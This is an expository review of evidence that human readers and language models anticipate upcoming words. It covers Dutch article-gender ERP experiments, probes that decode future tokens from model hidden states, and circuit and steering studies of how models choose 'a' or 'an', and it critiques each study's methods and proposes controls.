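Fleur and colleagues tested whether readers respond to a wrong article because they had predicted a different article or because it changes their prediction of the noun. Dutch marks gender on the definite articles, "de" and "het", but not on the indefinite article, "een". They wrote 160 stories in two versions, which led readers to expect the same noun in either a definite or an indefinite phrase.

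In one version of a story, a religious family goes on Sunday morning, as always, to …, and nearly everyone expects "de kerk" (the church). In the other version, the narrator's religious mother is on holiday and the family immediately looks for …, and readers expect "een kerk" (a church). Both versions then continue with a definite article, in either "de kerk" or "het gebedshuis" (the house of worship).

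A reader who predicted "een" is wrong about the article whether "de" or "het" appears. If the brain only registers a conflict with the predicted article, the article's gender should make no difference in this version. But if readers use the article to revise their prediction of the noun, "het" should matter in both versions, because it rules out "kerk".

In the first experiment, with 48 readers, gender had an effect, but it was unclear whether the effect differed between the versions. The researchers then searched the recordings for the place and time where it differed most, and found the largest difference at the very back of the head between 300 and 400 milliseconds. They registered this choice before testing 80 new people. The table gives the effect of the wrong gender in this second experiment, in microvolts.

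| Where and when | Readers expected "de" or "het" | Readers expected "een" |
|---|---|---|
| Very back of the head, 300–400 ms | −0.78 | −0.05 |
| Middle and back of the head, 500–700 ms | −0.62 | −0.50 |

The earlier response depended on whether readers had expected a definite article, as it should if they had predicted the article itself. The later response was about the same size in both versions, as it should be if readers were revising their prediction of the noun. Fleur and colleagues conclude that readers do both. The earlier result is more convincing than most in this field because they found the pattern by exploring one set of recordings, said exactly where it should appear in the next, and found it there at almost the same size. Nobody has yet done this for "a" and "an".

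The two responses correspond quite well to the systems described above. A system that stored only the probabilities of articles would produce the earlier response. When readers expect "de", it is highly probable and "het" is not. When they expect "een", "de" and "het" are about equally surprising, because volunteers wrote each only about 1% of the time. A system seems to need information about the noun to produce the later response.

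The match is not exact, because only 20 volunteers completed each version of a story. A test of that size cannot distinguish an article with a probability of 2% from one with a probability of 0.1%, a difference of more than 4 bits of surprisal. A system that predicted only articles might therefore still have responded more to "het" than to "de" in the second version.

An exploratory analysis of both experiments gives further evidence that readers revise their prediction of the noun. Fleur and colleagues asked new volunteers to continue the stories after the wrong article, which sometimes pointed to a particular alternative. A reader who expects "het boek" and sees "de", for instance, might switch to "roman" (novel). Unexpected nouns that became more predictable after the article produced smaller N400s, even when the analysis controlled for their plausibility, length, frequency and similarity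 in meaning to the original noun. A system with only article probabilities could not make this revision. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, so they ask for confirmation.

This doesn't carry over directly to sound, since "de" and "het" depend only on the noun's gender. The stories were also extremely predictable, with the expected article and noun each having an average cloze probability above 90%, so they provide no evidence about weak or graded predictions.

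But experimenters could adapt the design to English by writing sentences that lead readers to expect "the kite" or "his kite", and then continuing them with "a" or "an". Both articles would be unexpected, so a difference between them would be harder to explain as a conflict with a predicted article. The difference could still come from an association between "a" and the meaning of "kite".

To rule that out as well, the experiment would need nouns that readers had never seen with "a" or "an". Researchers could teach people that "ipple" means a kind of kite, using the word only after "the" and "my", so that they couldn't learn to associate the object with "an". If these readers expected "ipple" and responded differently to "a", they would have to be using the word's first sound, or at least its first letter. If the effect were as small as in recent estimates, the experiment might need more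 than a thousand readers.

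## Reading future words from a model's hidden states

Experimenters have to use a human reader's response to "an" to infer which noun the reader expects. With a language model, they can look for "kite" in the hidden state at "fly", before the article appears. Since 2023, several groups have trained probes to predict later words, or the subject of the next paragraph, from hidden states, and the probes often do far better than chance. However, a probe can succeed for several reasons, and only some of them involve lookahead.

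### How a decoding study works

The researchers run a model on a large collection of text. At some position t, they save the hidden state from one layer and note which token the model produces k places later. Thousands of these pairs serve as training data for the probe. A linear probe computes

scores = A h + c

where h is the saved state and training sets A and c. Every token in the vocabulary gets a score, and the probe guesses the token with the highest one. The researchers then try the probe on new text and report how often its guess matches the token that the model went on to produce. Lookahead begins at k = 2.

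The accuracy means little by itself. A probe that ignored h and always guessed a comma would sometimes be right, and one that knew only the current word would do better still. After "Madison", for example, "Garden" is a good guess for the word two places on. The useful quantity is therefore a difference:

gain = accuracy from the hidden state − accuracy from the text alone

Whether a probe does better than guessing from the text depends on the predictor doing the guessing. The prompt determines the hidden states, so a good enough predictor that read the whole prompt would always match the probe. A comparison with a simpler predictor can still show that the model's processing has made the future word easier to extract.

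### Two tokens ahead in GPT-J

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much a single hidden state reveals about the tokens after the next one. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. In one of their examples, "Madison Square Garden is located in" continues with "New York City". At "in", the model is about to produce "New", so the question is whether the state there also reveals "York".

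They trained linear probes on 100,000 positions. They also used GPT-J itself as the decoder, by copying the state at "in" into a run of the model on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and checking whether the model produced "York". Prompts made of ordinary words worked poorly, so they trained a prompt of ten adjustable vectors to extract as much as possible from the state.

On 1,000 test positions, the trained prompt gave the right token two places ahead just over 48% of the time. The linear probes were right about 25% of the time with states from the same layer, and a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, was right 20% of the time. The trained prompt was most accurate with states from the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to read from the last layer.

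The gap between 48% and 20% probably overstates what the hidden state contributed. When Pal and colleagues tested for "York", they included the word "New" as ordinary text in the altered run. GPT-J could then use all its layers to predict what follows "New", while the bigram model had only a table of word pairs. A closer comparison would keep the trained prompt and the word "New" but leave out the transplanted state.

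The choice of test positions also raised the probes' accuracy. The researchers tested only positions where the model, GPT-J, had predicted the next token correctly, and they drew these from its training data, the Pile, so GPT-J may have memorised some of the phrases. Accuracy rose with the model's confidence, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. Future tokens are easiest to decode where the text is most predictable, which is also where the recordings of listeners' brains showed the strongest apparent traces of coming words. Accuracy for names of several tokens was 44%, slightly lower than for text in general, so the probes were not just completing famous names.

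### Stored for later, or useful now

Even if the state at "in" contains "York", the model may not have put it there to predict "York". Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token because a later position will need it. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and some of this happens to be useful later too.

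Pre-caching can arise because a model at one position can read the hidden states of earlier positions, through a mechanism called attention. If better information at position i would have reduced the error at a later position j, training adjusts the computation at i too. Write θᵢ for the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, a measure of how badly the model predicted the token there. The training signal is

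Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with j ≥ i

The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction, and the terms with j > i train earlier positions to compute information that helps later predictions. Wu and colleagues deleted the terms with j > i, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but it was not trained to store information in them for later predictions.

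They first built an artificial task in which pre-caching helps. The model receives a stream of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current number, x. When a signal is on, it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers instead. A two-layer model can do this if it computes each sine as the number arrives, but it has great difficulty if it waits until the signal. The models' losses were below 0.1 with ordinary training and between 0.97 and 1.26 with myopic training. A model that always answered zero would have scored 1.26. Sin(10x) could also be read from the first layer of the ordinary models with linear probes. The probes could not have computed it from x alone, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear correlation.

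The results for natural language were quite different. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the next token, reading an ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%, so pre-caching contributed little. The third row suggests that the ordinary model also gave up little next-token performance, since a model that could use all its computation for the next token, with the earlier states supplied, had a loss only 0.02 lower.

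In another family of models, Pythia, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. These models had ordinary training before the experiment, so the myopic versions first had to unlearn any pre-caching, and the gap may partly reflect how hard that was. All the models are also very small by current standards.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in very small models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 after myopic training and 2.53 after ordinary training, so size is evidently not the only factor. They then switched off features one at a time in Google's Gemma 2 2B and compared each feature's effect on the next token with its effect on later tokens. If lookahead depended on pre-caching,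 a linear decoder for later tokens should rely most on the features that mainly affect those tokens. But the correlation between the decoder's reliance on a feature and that feature's relative effect on later tokens was negative at every distance they tried, up to five tokens ahead.

Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about what such decoders usually detect, but a correlation across all features could easily miss a few that prepare a particular word.

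A small myopia gap is not evidence against backward planning, because a breadcrumb can also represent a future word. Representing "kite" after "fly" helps a model choose between "a" and "an". This representation is a breadcrumb because it improves the next-token prediction, and it is also what the a/an test looks for. Conversely, pre-cached information need not be about future tokens. The sines in the artificial task were pre-cached, but they described numbers the model had already received.

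### Predicting properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked much further ahead. They recorded hidden states at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained probes to predict six properties of the response: its length, the number of steps in a solution, the animal in a story, the option chosen in a multiple-choice question, whether a chosen option would be correct, and whether the model would judge a statement correctly.

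Dong and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with the versions not tuned for chat. For the chat models, the lengths and numbers of steps that the probes predicted correlated strongly with the real ones. On the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing. Probes trained on one dataset did worse on another of the same kind, but still better than chance. Within a model family, the probes worked better on larger models. Dong and colleagues had decided in advance to count any non-trivial success by a probe as planning, so they concluded that the models plan their responses.

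Beating random guessing is weak evidence of planning, because the prompt alone can predict features of the response. Anyone who reads "Write a haiku" knows that the response will be short. Hard maths problems need more steps, and obscure medical questions attract more wrong answers, though a model is unlikely to plan a wrong answer. The probes may have detected only the subject or difficulty of the prompt. The tests across datasets rule out a quirk of one dataset, but they don't rule out this explanation, because hard problems need more steps in all of them.

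The team also applied the probes while the model was writing. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, which they interpret as an initial outline followed by more local writing. But they had trained the probes on states from the end of the prompt. A state in the middle of a sentence may encode the same information differently, so accuracy could have fallen because the probes work less well on those states.

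In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal test and then intervened. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for another sentence that introduced an animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals, usually at least 600. The probes again worked well on Llama-3-8B, with F1 scores between 0.6 and 0.7. (F1 combines false alarms and misses in one number, and random guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25.)

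They then replaced the hidden states in every layer at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If these states determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other one. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and in more than 70% the animal did not change.

This test is inconclusive because the model could still access the earlier words of the original prompt, where it might also have stored the animal or from which it might have worked it out again. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features could be involved, and that the intervention worked somewhat better in Llama-3-8B, the only model that both teams tested. Even so, the states from which the probe could decode the animal usually did not control which animal appeared.

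They also doubt that the task requires planning. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so the model could have selected "fox" only when it reached the noun.

### The next paragraph

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, 2025) used more informative comparisons. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 100,000 responses. Pochinkov took the hidden states at the blank lines between paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the paragraph that followed. One decoder copied the states into an otherwise empty context and let Llama continue writing. The other translated them into a vector for SONAR, a separate system that converts vectors to text. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini rated the reconstructed paragraph as at least in a similar field to the original.

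| What the decoder received | Similar field |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Hidden states, continued by Llama | 53% |
| First 5 tokens of the real paragraph | 62% |
| Hidden states, translated through SONAR | 83% |
| First 10 tokens of the real paragraph | 84% |
| All the preceding text | 99% |

The states clearly contain some information about the next paragraph, but how specific it is depends on the decoder. SONAR's paragraphs usually had the right subject, but only 2% were mostly coherent. Llama's continuations were more coherent but strayed from the subject more often.

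Pochinkov judges both methods to be about as good as seeing five tokens of the real paragraph, and suggests that models plan or keep track of context at least that far ahead. But this comparison measures how much information the hidden state holds about the paragraph, not how far ahead the model looks. "Simple Recipe for an" reveals most of the subject, and a state that encoded only "recipe" might do as well without representing any particular later word. The model can also use the subject immediately, to predict the first token of the new paragraph.

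The last row of the table shows that most of what the probes found can be predicted from the text alone. A later paper, also called *ParaScopes* (2025), adopts the principle that a decoder with access to the model's internal state should beat baselines without it. *ParaScopes* deliberately leaves aside whether models plan in a cognitive sense.

Pochinkov also tested when the information appears, using prompts that asked Gemma-2-9B for a paragraph on one topic and then a paragraph on another. The second topic was almost undetectable in states before the blank line between the paragraphs, even though the prompt had already specified it, but it was detectable from the blank line onwards. The model may retrieve the second topic only when it needs it, but the decoder could also have missed it earlier. The decoder worked by continuing from the chosen token, and the natural continuation from the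 middle of a paragraph is more of the same paragraph, whatever else the state contains. Pochinkov considers the evidence for explicit planning in Llama weak.

### How far ahead, and how many alternatives

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, were worried that a probe can add knowledge of its own, so they measured shared information without training anything to predict the answer. An auxiliary network first compressed groups of hidden states into short codes. The network learned only to reconstruct the states. The researchers then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information:

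I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here a and b run over the possible codes. The result is zero if knowing A doesn't help predict B. A was the code for the states the model computed while reading the prompt, and B was the code for the final-layer state just before some later token.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models on artificial tasks. In one, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar, and the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In another, the model read a list of links and wrote a route from a start to a goal. The mutual information stayed high in this task, and on short routes the prompt states contained more information about the second intermediate stop than the first. They suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

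Each routing puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy that shared no stops with them. When the model wrote one correct route, its hidden states had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the other correct route as with the decoy. On longer puzzles, which the model solved only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. The model evidently retained something about routes it did not take. But a state that recorded only which stops connect to the goal could produce the same pattern, even if the model never treated the second route as an option. The researchers use mutual information only to compare results within a task, not as a direct measure of planning.

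### Counting by twos

A probe can decode a future word from a model's hidden states even when the model has not planned that word. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. To continue after 4, this model only has to represent 4 and add 2, so it needs no representation of 10. Yet a probe can learn from its training data that 10 comes three places after 4, and it will be right every time. It could do the same for the number a hundred places later. Because the probe has learned the connection between 4 and 10 itself, its accuracy does not show whether the model has made that connection.

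Mutual information has the same problem. Suppose the model starts from one of eight equally likely numbers and counts by twos. The state at the first number then has 3 bits of information about the number ten places later, the maximum possible, even though the model computes only the next number at each step. A long horizon may therefore mean only that the sequence is predictable. That could explain part of the difference between the two artificial tasks, since a sentence can branch at every word, while each routing puzzle has only two correct answers.

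The argument also applies to ordinary text, although such text is less rigid than counting. A model reading about a boy on a breezy day has to represent the boy, the breeze and flying to choose its next word. These strongly predict "kite", so a probe can learn to use them whether or not the model has represented a kite.

A probe may also find information that the model has computed but doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen cite experiments from 2021 in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found this. Another case may be the couplet models whose rhymes could be decoded but not changed by swapping the state. Rofin and colleagues give a clear example from a model trained to produce legal moves in Othello. Probes could recover the contents of squares that had no bearing on the next move, though less accurately than the contents of squares that did. Rofin's team traced the training signal and found that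 most of this information was there because the model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at one point in the game also runs at points where it is useless.

Decoding a future word therefore has much the same weakness as the N400 at the noun, which fits both prediction and integration. A probe can succeed if the model has represented "kite", but also if it has represented only the breeze and the boy. If both explanations make success about equally likely, the Bayes factor is close to 1 and the result barely helps to choose between them.

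The hidden state does come before the word, which rules out integration, but not a correlation like the one between "Sherlock" and "Holmes".

### Controls for a probe

The most important control is a similar probe that has no access to the model. It might use the words of the prompt, or vectors from a separate text encoder. In the story task, it would try to predict the fox from "Mia and Dad were busy polishing their car". Comparing the two probes takes more data than comparing one probe with chance. If a fifth of 600 stories are set aside for testing, an accuracy of 70% on those 120 stories has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 120), or about 4 percentage points, so a lead of 5 points over the text-only probe could easily be noise.

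Researchers can also shuffle the answers among the training examples and train the probe again. Its accuracy should drop to that of always guessing the most common answer. If they repeat the entire search with shuffled answers, they also learn how much accuracy they gained by picking the best of many probes. Dong and colleagues tried eleven probe sizes at every layer, or 352 probes for a model with 32 layers. A three-way split of the data lets researchers choose the best probe on separate validation data, which removes most of this advantage.

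But shuffling also breaks the link between the prompt and the response. A probe that only detects "Write a haiku" in the prompt will do far better with the real answers than with shuffled ones, so passing this control doesn't show that a probe has found a plan. Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter control in 2019, which gives each word a random label and keeps that label the same wherever the word appears. A probe that learns these labels too has enough capacity to memorise, which makes its success on the real task less impressive.

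Another option is to run the same text through an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Its hidden states still contain a scrambled version of the prompt, even though it has had no training on English. If a probe predicts the trained model's responses just as well from these states, training has not made the answer any easier to extract. If the probe does better with the trained model's states, the reason may only be that they represent the story's subject more clearly.

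The last control resembles the placebo test on the voltage before the article. It uses pairs of prompts that are identical up to a deciding word, such as "the boy went outside to fly" and "the boy went outside to sail". At "outside", the model has processed the same words in both prompts, so its hidden states are the same. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, a probe at that position can't predict whether "kite" or "boat" is coming with more than 50% accuracy. Higher accuracy there would mean that the pairs don't match, perhaps because the prompts about kites mention breezy days more often. Accuracy should rise only at the verb, but the probe could then be detecting "fly" itself, so the text-only probe must be given the verb too.

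## The a/an test applied to language models

A language model generates its own article when producing text, so a researcher can begin by checking whether the article fits the noun that follows.

Correct agreement is weak evidence of lookahead. A model may write "an" because it already represents "accountant", or it may write "an" for some other reason and then pick a noun that begins with a vowel sound. Suppose that, for the fragment "Someone who handles financial records is", a model stored only a 60% probability of "an". Like the system described earlier for readers, it would have the sum of the noun probabilities but not the nouns. It would write "an" 60% of the time and continue with "accountant" or "auditor", and otherwise write "a" and continue with "bookkeeper". Every sentence would be grammatical, although the model never represented anything beyond the next token. To rule this out,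 researchers have to examine the model at the moment it chooses the article.

### A neuron that promotes "an"

*We found an neuron in GPT-2* (2023) describes an early attempt at the test. Prompts that made GPT-2 predict "an" were hard to find, so the work moved from the smallest version of the model to GPT-2 Large. A sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", gave "an" a probability of 64%. Changing the apple tree to a lemon tree made the model predict "a" instead.

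They then ran the lemon prompt again, restoring activations from the apple prompt one neuron at a time. Restoring a single neuron in layer 31 recovered half the difference between the scores for "an" and "a". This neuron is most active just before "an" in ordinary text, and its output closely matches the vector the model uses for "an".

This neuron pushes the model towards "an" but does not represent an apple. Something earlier in the model has to activate it when the sentence mentions an apple tree, and the authors say they cannot yet fully explain how GPT-2 selects the article. Their prompt also contains the word "apple", so the model could have copied the noun instead of anticipating it.

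In a sample of about 10 million tokens, "an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. The paper calls this under-prediction, but a calibrated model could produce the same gap. In contexts where the model gives "a" a probability of 50% and "an" 30%, "an" is never the top prediction, even though it should appear 30% of the time.

### Two conditions and three tasks

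Hanna and Ameisen (ICLR 2026) say that a model plans only if one representation causes both the later word (forward planning) and the words before it that make it fit (backward planning), so agreement alone is not enough. The later word must also come at least two tokens after the end of the input. In the sentence about financial records, the input ends at "is", the article is the next token, and "accountant" is the one after that. This is the shortest distance that qualifies, and the article is the only word that has to fit "accountant".

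The researchers tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Of these, 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". Before each description, they put a randomly chosen completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", because the models otherwise tended to omit the article. Two similar tasks used English verbs and Spanish articles.

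The table gives each model's recall of the rarer form, meaning how often it was the model's top prediction when it was correct.

| Task | Example | Recall of the rarer form |
|---|---|---|
| a/an | "Someone who handles financial records is" (an accountant) | "an": none at 0.6B and 1.7B, rising through 4B and 8B, over 80% at 14B |
| is/are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" (is 1) | "is": very low at 0.6B and 1.7B, just below chance at 4B, perfect from 8B |
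| el/la | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (el pulpo, the octopus) | "la": rises with size but never exceeds 60% |

Recall of "a" was above 80% for every model, but this means little by itself because a model that always wrote "a" would have 100% recall of "a" and get 77% of all descriptions right. The useful evidence comes from the 105 descriptions that call for "an". But recall counts only top predictions, so a small model that raised the probability of "an" from 5% to 40% would still score zero.

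A low score can also mean that the model was predicting a different noun. "A bookkeeper" is a reasonable answer to the description of an accountant, but it counts as an error. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, the larger models produced the expected noun more than 80% of the time. But "an" rules out "bookkeeper", just as "a" ruled out "airplane" when volunteers continued the breezy-day sentence. The result therefore shows that the models can produce the expected noun once the article is given, but not that they would have selected it beforehand.

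The is/are task avoids this problem because each sentence has only one correct number. The small models could do the subtraction, since they always gave the right number when the researchers supplied the verb. But the result did not affect their own choice of verb, and they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

### From activations to a circuit

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to break the models' internal activity into features, 163,840 for each layer. Every layer of a language model has a feed-forward block in addition to attention, and this block processes each position separately. The transcoders replace the feed-forward blocks.

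A transcoder only approximates its block, so for each prompt the researchers add back the difference between the block's real output and the transcoder's. This makes the substitute model's output exactly match the original's on that prompt, though not on others.

They then hold two things fixed. One is the attention pattern, which determines how much each position takes from earlier ones. The other is a set of scaling factors that keep the hidden states at a standard size. After that, the route from one feature to the next involves only addition and multiplication by constants, so the researchers can calculate its strength exactly. For two features at the same position, leaving aside the fixed scaling and any route through attention, it is

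direct effect of feature i on feature j = zᵢ (bᵢ · aⱼ)

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i, bᵢ is the vector that it adds to the hidden state, and aⱼ is the vector with which the later feature j reads from that state. If aⱼ is replaced by the output vector for "an", the formula gives the feature's direct effect on the score of "an".

Repeating this for many pairs of features produces a graph, with the words of the prompt at one end and the scores of possible next tokens at the other. The researchers keep at most 7,500 features, prune the least influential before inspecting the graph, and group features that seem to have the same meaning. They call the result a feature circuit. In the largest model's circuit for the financial-records sentence, features for "accountant" activate a feature that promotes words beginning with "acc", and these in turn activate features that promote "an".

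The circuit leaves out any effect a feature has on which earlier words the model attends to, because the calculation holds the attention pattern fixed.

Someone who expects a plan could easily find one when labelling a graph by hand, so Hanna and Ameisen wrote a rule for selecting what they call planning features. A feature qualifies if it is active at the last word of the prompt and either promotes the expected noun (or the beginning of it) or has that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activate it most. In the "an" sentences, more of the circuit's total influence passed through these features when the model chose the right article than when it chose the wrong one. The share was small even then, which makes sense because much of the circuit is needed to determine that an article should come next.

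### Removing and strengthening the features

A circuit is a calculation about the model, so the researchers also intervened on the model. They set its planning features to zero in sentences where it had chosen the correct article, and multiplied them by five in sentences where it had chosen the wrong one. They then measured the change in the probability of the correct article.

Setting the features to zero lowered the probability of "an" where "an" was correct, and multiplying them raised it considerably. Both interventions worked in the 4B and 8B models as well as in the 14B one, so the mid-sized models seem to have much of the same mechanism, even though it works less reliably in them. In the is/are task, the interventions likewise affected only the sentences that needed "is". In Spanish they had almost no effect, mainly because the rule identified few planning features. Many of those it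 did identify responded to the English word for the object, which has no gender.

As a control, the researchers applied the same changes to an equal number of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Setting random features to zero occasionally did harm, but multiplying them did not help. This makes it unlikely that just any large disturbance would have produced "an". The control is still fairly weak, because a random feature may have nothing to do with nouns. A stricter control would strengthen the features for a different noun. Strengthening the features for "actor" should also produce "an", while strengthening those for "bookkeeper" should produce "a".

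Hanna and Ameisen came close to this in an experiment in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten sentences, they weakened the features for the sentence's noun and strengthened those for a noun from another sentence. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases in the least successful model and 52% in the most successful. This is better evidence that the features carry something specific to a noun, though ten sentences are very few.

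They also considered a simpler explanation for the English results. The vector for "accountant" might happen to resemble the vector for "an", so strengthening one would automatically promote the other. To test this, they multiplied the planning features while freezing all other features at their original values.

To see what freezing does, suppose the "accountant" feature adds 0.2 to the score of "an" directly and another 1.5 by activating a second feature that promotes "an". Multiplying the "accountant" feature by five adds four times its original contribution. If both effects grow in proportion, the score rises by 4 × 1.7 = 6.8, which multiplies the odds of "an" against "a" by about 900. With the second feature frozen, the score rises by only 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the odds roughly double.

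In the real experiment, the effects were much weaker with the other features frozen, and multiplying the planning features hurt as often as it helped. Resemblance between the two vectors therefore cannot explain most of the result, which depends on the features in between.

### Why only "an"?

The interventions had almost no effect on sentences that called for "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that "a" is the default, so a model needs information about the noun only to override it. If so, a model can write "a teacher" correctly without representing "teacher" in advance, and most correct articles in ordinary English are not evidence of backward planning, even in a model capable of it.

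Part of the asymmetry may come from measuring the effect in probabilities. If removing the planning features always lowered the correct article's logit by 1 relative to its competitor, an article with a probability of 60% would fall to 36%, but one with a probability of 98% would fall only to 95%. Measuring changes in log odds would show whether the features for "a" nouns really contribute less. The choice of scale also affected the conclusions about readers, which depended on whether the analysis used cloze or its logarithm.

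This cannot explain everything, because multiplying the features also did not help in the sentences where a model had failed to choose "a", even though the probability of "a" had room to rise there. The default explanation probably accounts for more of the pattern.

### What the "accountant" feature represents

The label "accountant" could be too specific. A prompt about financial records would also activate a feature for accounting in general, just as the breeze and the boy could let a probe predict "kite". The model might have learned that "an" often comes next in texts about accounting, without selecting a particular noun.

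Descriptions of accountants and bookkeepers would help separate the two explanations, because the subject is nearly the same but one noun takes "an" and the other takes "a". A feature for the subject should be active for both descriptions, so it could not determine the article by itself, while a feature for the noun should be active mainly for one.

The selection rule guarantees some of what the researchers wanted to find. It picks features because they promote "accountant", so they will look like a plan to write "accountant". But the rule does not refer to the article, so the features' effect on "an" is a real finding. This is like choosing electrodes where the brain responds to nouns and then testing them for a response to articles. The rule may still select for the article in some cases, because it also accepts features that promote the beginning of the noun, and "an" is the beginning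 of "anchor". Anyone repeating the analysis should check such words separately.

The rule can also miss plans for a noun that the researchers did not expect. In the 4B and 8B models, far fewer planning features were active in the "an" sentences the models got wrong than in those they got right. Hanna and Ameisen take this as a sign of an undeveloped mechanism, and they may be right. But a model that was about to write "a bookkeeper" would also have few active features for "accountant", and "a" would be the correct article for the noun it had planned.

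Another gap in the evidence for forward planning is that the effect on the article was shown in the descriptions and the effect on the noun in unrelated children's stories, whereas the definition requires one representation to cause both. When the researchers strengthened the same kind of features in the stories, the models often wrote the planned noun, which shows that the features can cause it to appear, but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The researchers see this result as more evidence that the features do not promote articles directly. A more direct check would remove the "accountant" features at "is", let the model finish the phrase, and record both the article and the noun.

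### One phrase, or two words?

"An accountant" is a common phrase, so a model might select it as a single unit even though it takes two or more tokens to write. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge this possibility but reply that the models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where a stored phrase is much less plausible.

This reply is reasonable but not decisive, because "there is 1" is also a common sequence. In any case, the objection is mostly about the word "planning". If the model has selected "an accountant" by the time it writes "an", it represents the noun before producing it, which is lookahead. But it might not start from the noun and work out which article fits.

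In the is/are task, the model might also be doing what *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls improvisation. One part of the model might make the verb singular without representing the number 1, and the verb would then lead the model to output a matching number.

They tested this on Google's Gemma 3 27B with questions such as how many of 7 keys are left after 4 are lost. At the question mark, they added a steering vector, the difference between the model's average hidden states for questions with the answer 1 and for those with the answer 3. With the vector added, the model's answer to the keys question included "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they put "is" into the answer without steering, the model never continued with "1". The steering must therefore have affected the number other than through the verb.

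That is good evidence against improvisation for the keys question, but steering worked unusually well there. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" and "1" only about 9% of the time each. In the other direction, it changed the verb to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number to 3. The vector can evidently change the verb without changing the number, so the verb may depend on a separate representation of singular and plural.

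The models also respond differently to a wrong verb. When given "is" where "are" was correct, Qwen-3 14B and 32B tended to change the number to 1, which Gemma never did. The smaller Qwen models kept the correct number regardless of the verb. Adapting to the wrong verb shows that a model is sensitive to agreement, but not whether it had represented the number beforehand.

### Steering from one noun to another

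Maar and colleagues also ran an a/an test on 23 models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote some questions that suggested one noun and others that either noun could answer. For each pair, they calculated a steering vector from the hidden states near the end of the questions and added it at one position in a new question. Steering from "elephant" towards "whale" made the answer "whale" and the article "a" more common, and "an" less common. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

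This seems to conflict with the finding that the smallest Qwen models never choose "an". Differences between the tests may explain this. Maar and colleagues counted articles in generated answers instead of top predictions, and kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer. They also showed every model one example with "a" and one with "an". Hanna and Ameisen showed a single random example, which would have contained "a" about three quarters of the time, and a weak model might have copied that article.

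The steering experiment covers many more models but is less specific about the cause. Questions about elephants and whales lead to different articles as well as different nouns, so the vector between them may contain a separate push towards "a". If that push changes the article, the model will then produce a noun that fits. Steering between two nouns that both take "an", such as "elephant" and "owl", would be a useful control, because the noun should change while the article stays the same. The researchers also reported the results for the layer and position where steering worked best, which probably exaggerates the effect, just as choosing the best electrode does.

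### The sound of a word the model has not written

An "accountant" feature could lead to "an" through a general rule about sounds or through an association with that particular noun. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tried to find out which. They trained a classifier to tell words that follow "a" from words that follow "an", using only a model's vectors for individual tokens. They trained it on words whose spelling matches their article, such as "banana" and "apple", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university".

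The classifier was right for 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 exceptions in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Spelling cannot explain this, though it could have explained the original results with readers. The information lay along a single direction in the space of token vectors. When Kim and Lee removed that direction, a new classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation.

They then created 500 invented words by generating random token vectors, and varied only the part of each vector that lay along this direction. The models had to translate a Chinese sentence containing the invented word into English. As that part increased, the models switched from "a" to "an". This is close to the proposed experiment in which readers learn the word "ipple", since the models had never seen the invented words after either article. The result shows that the models have a general rule,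 but not that they look ahead, because the word was already in the prompt.

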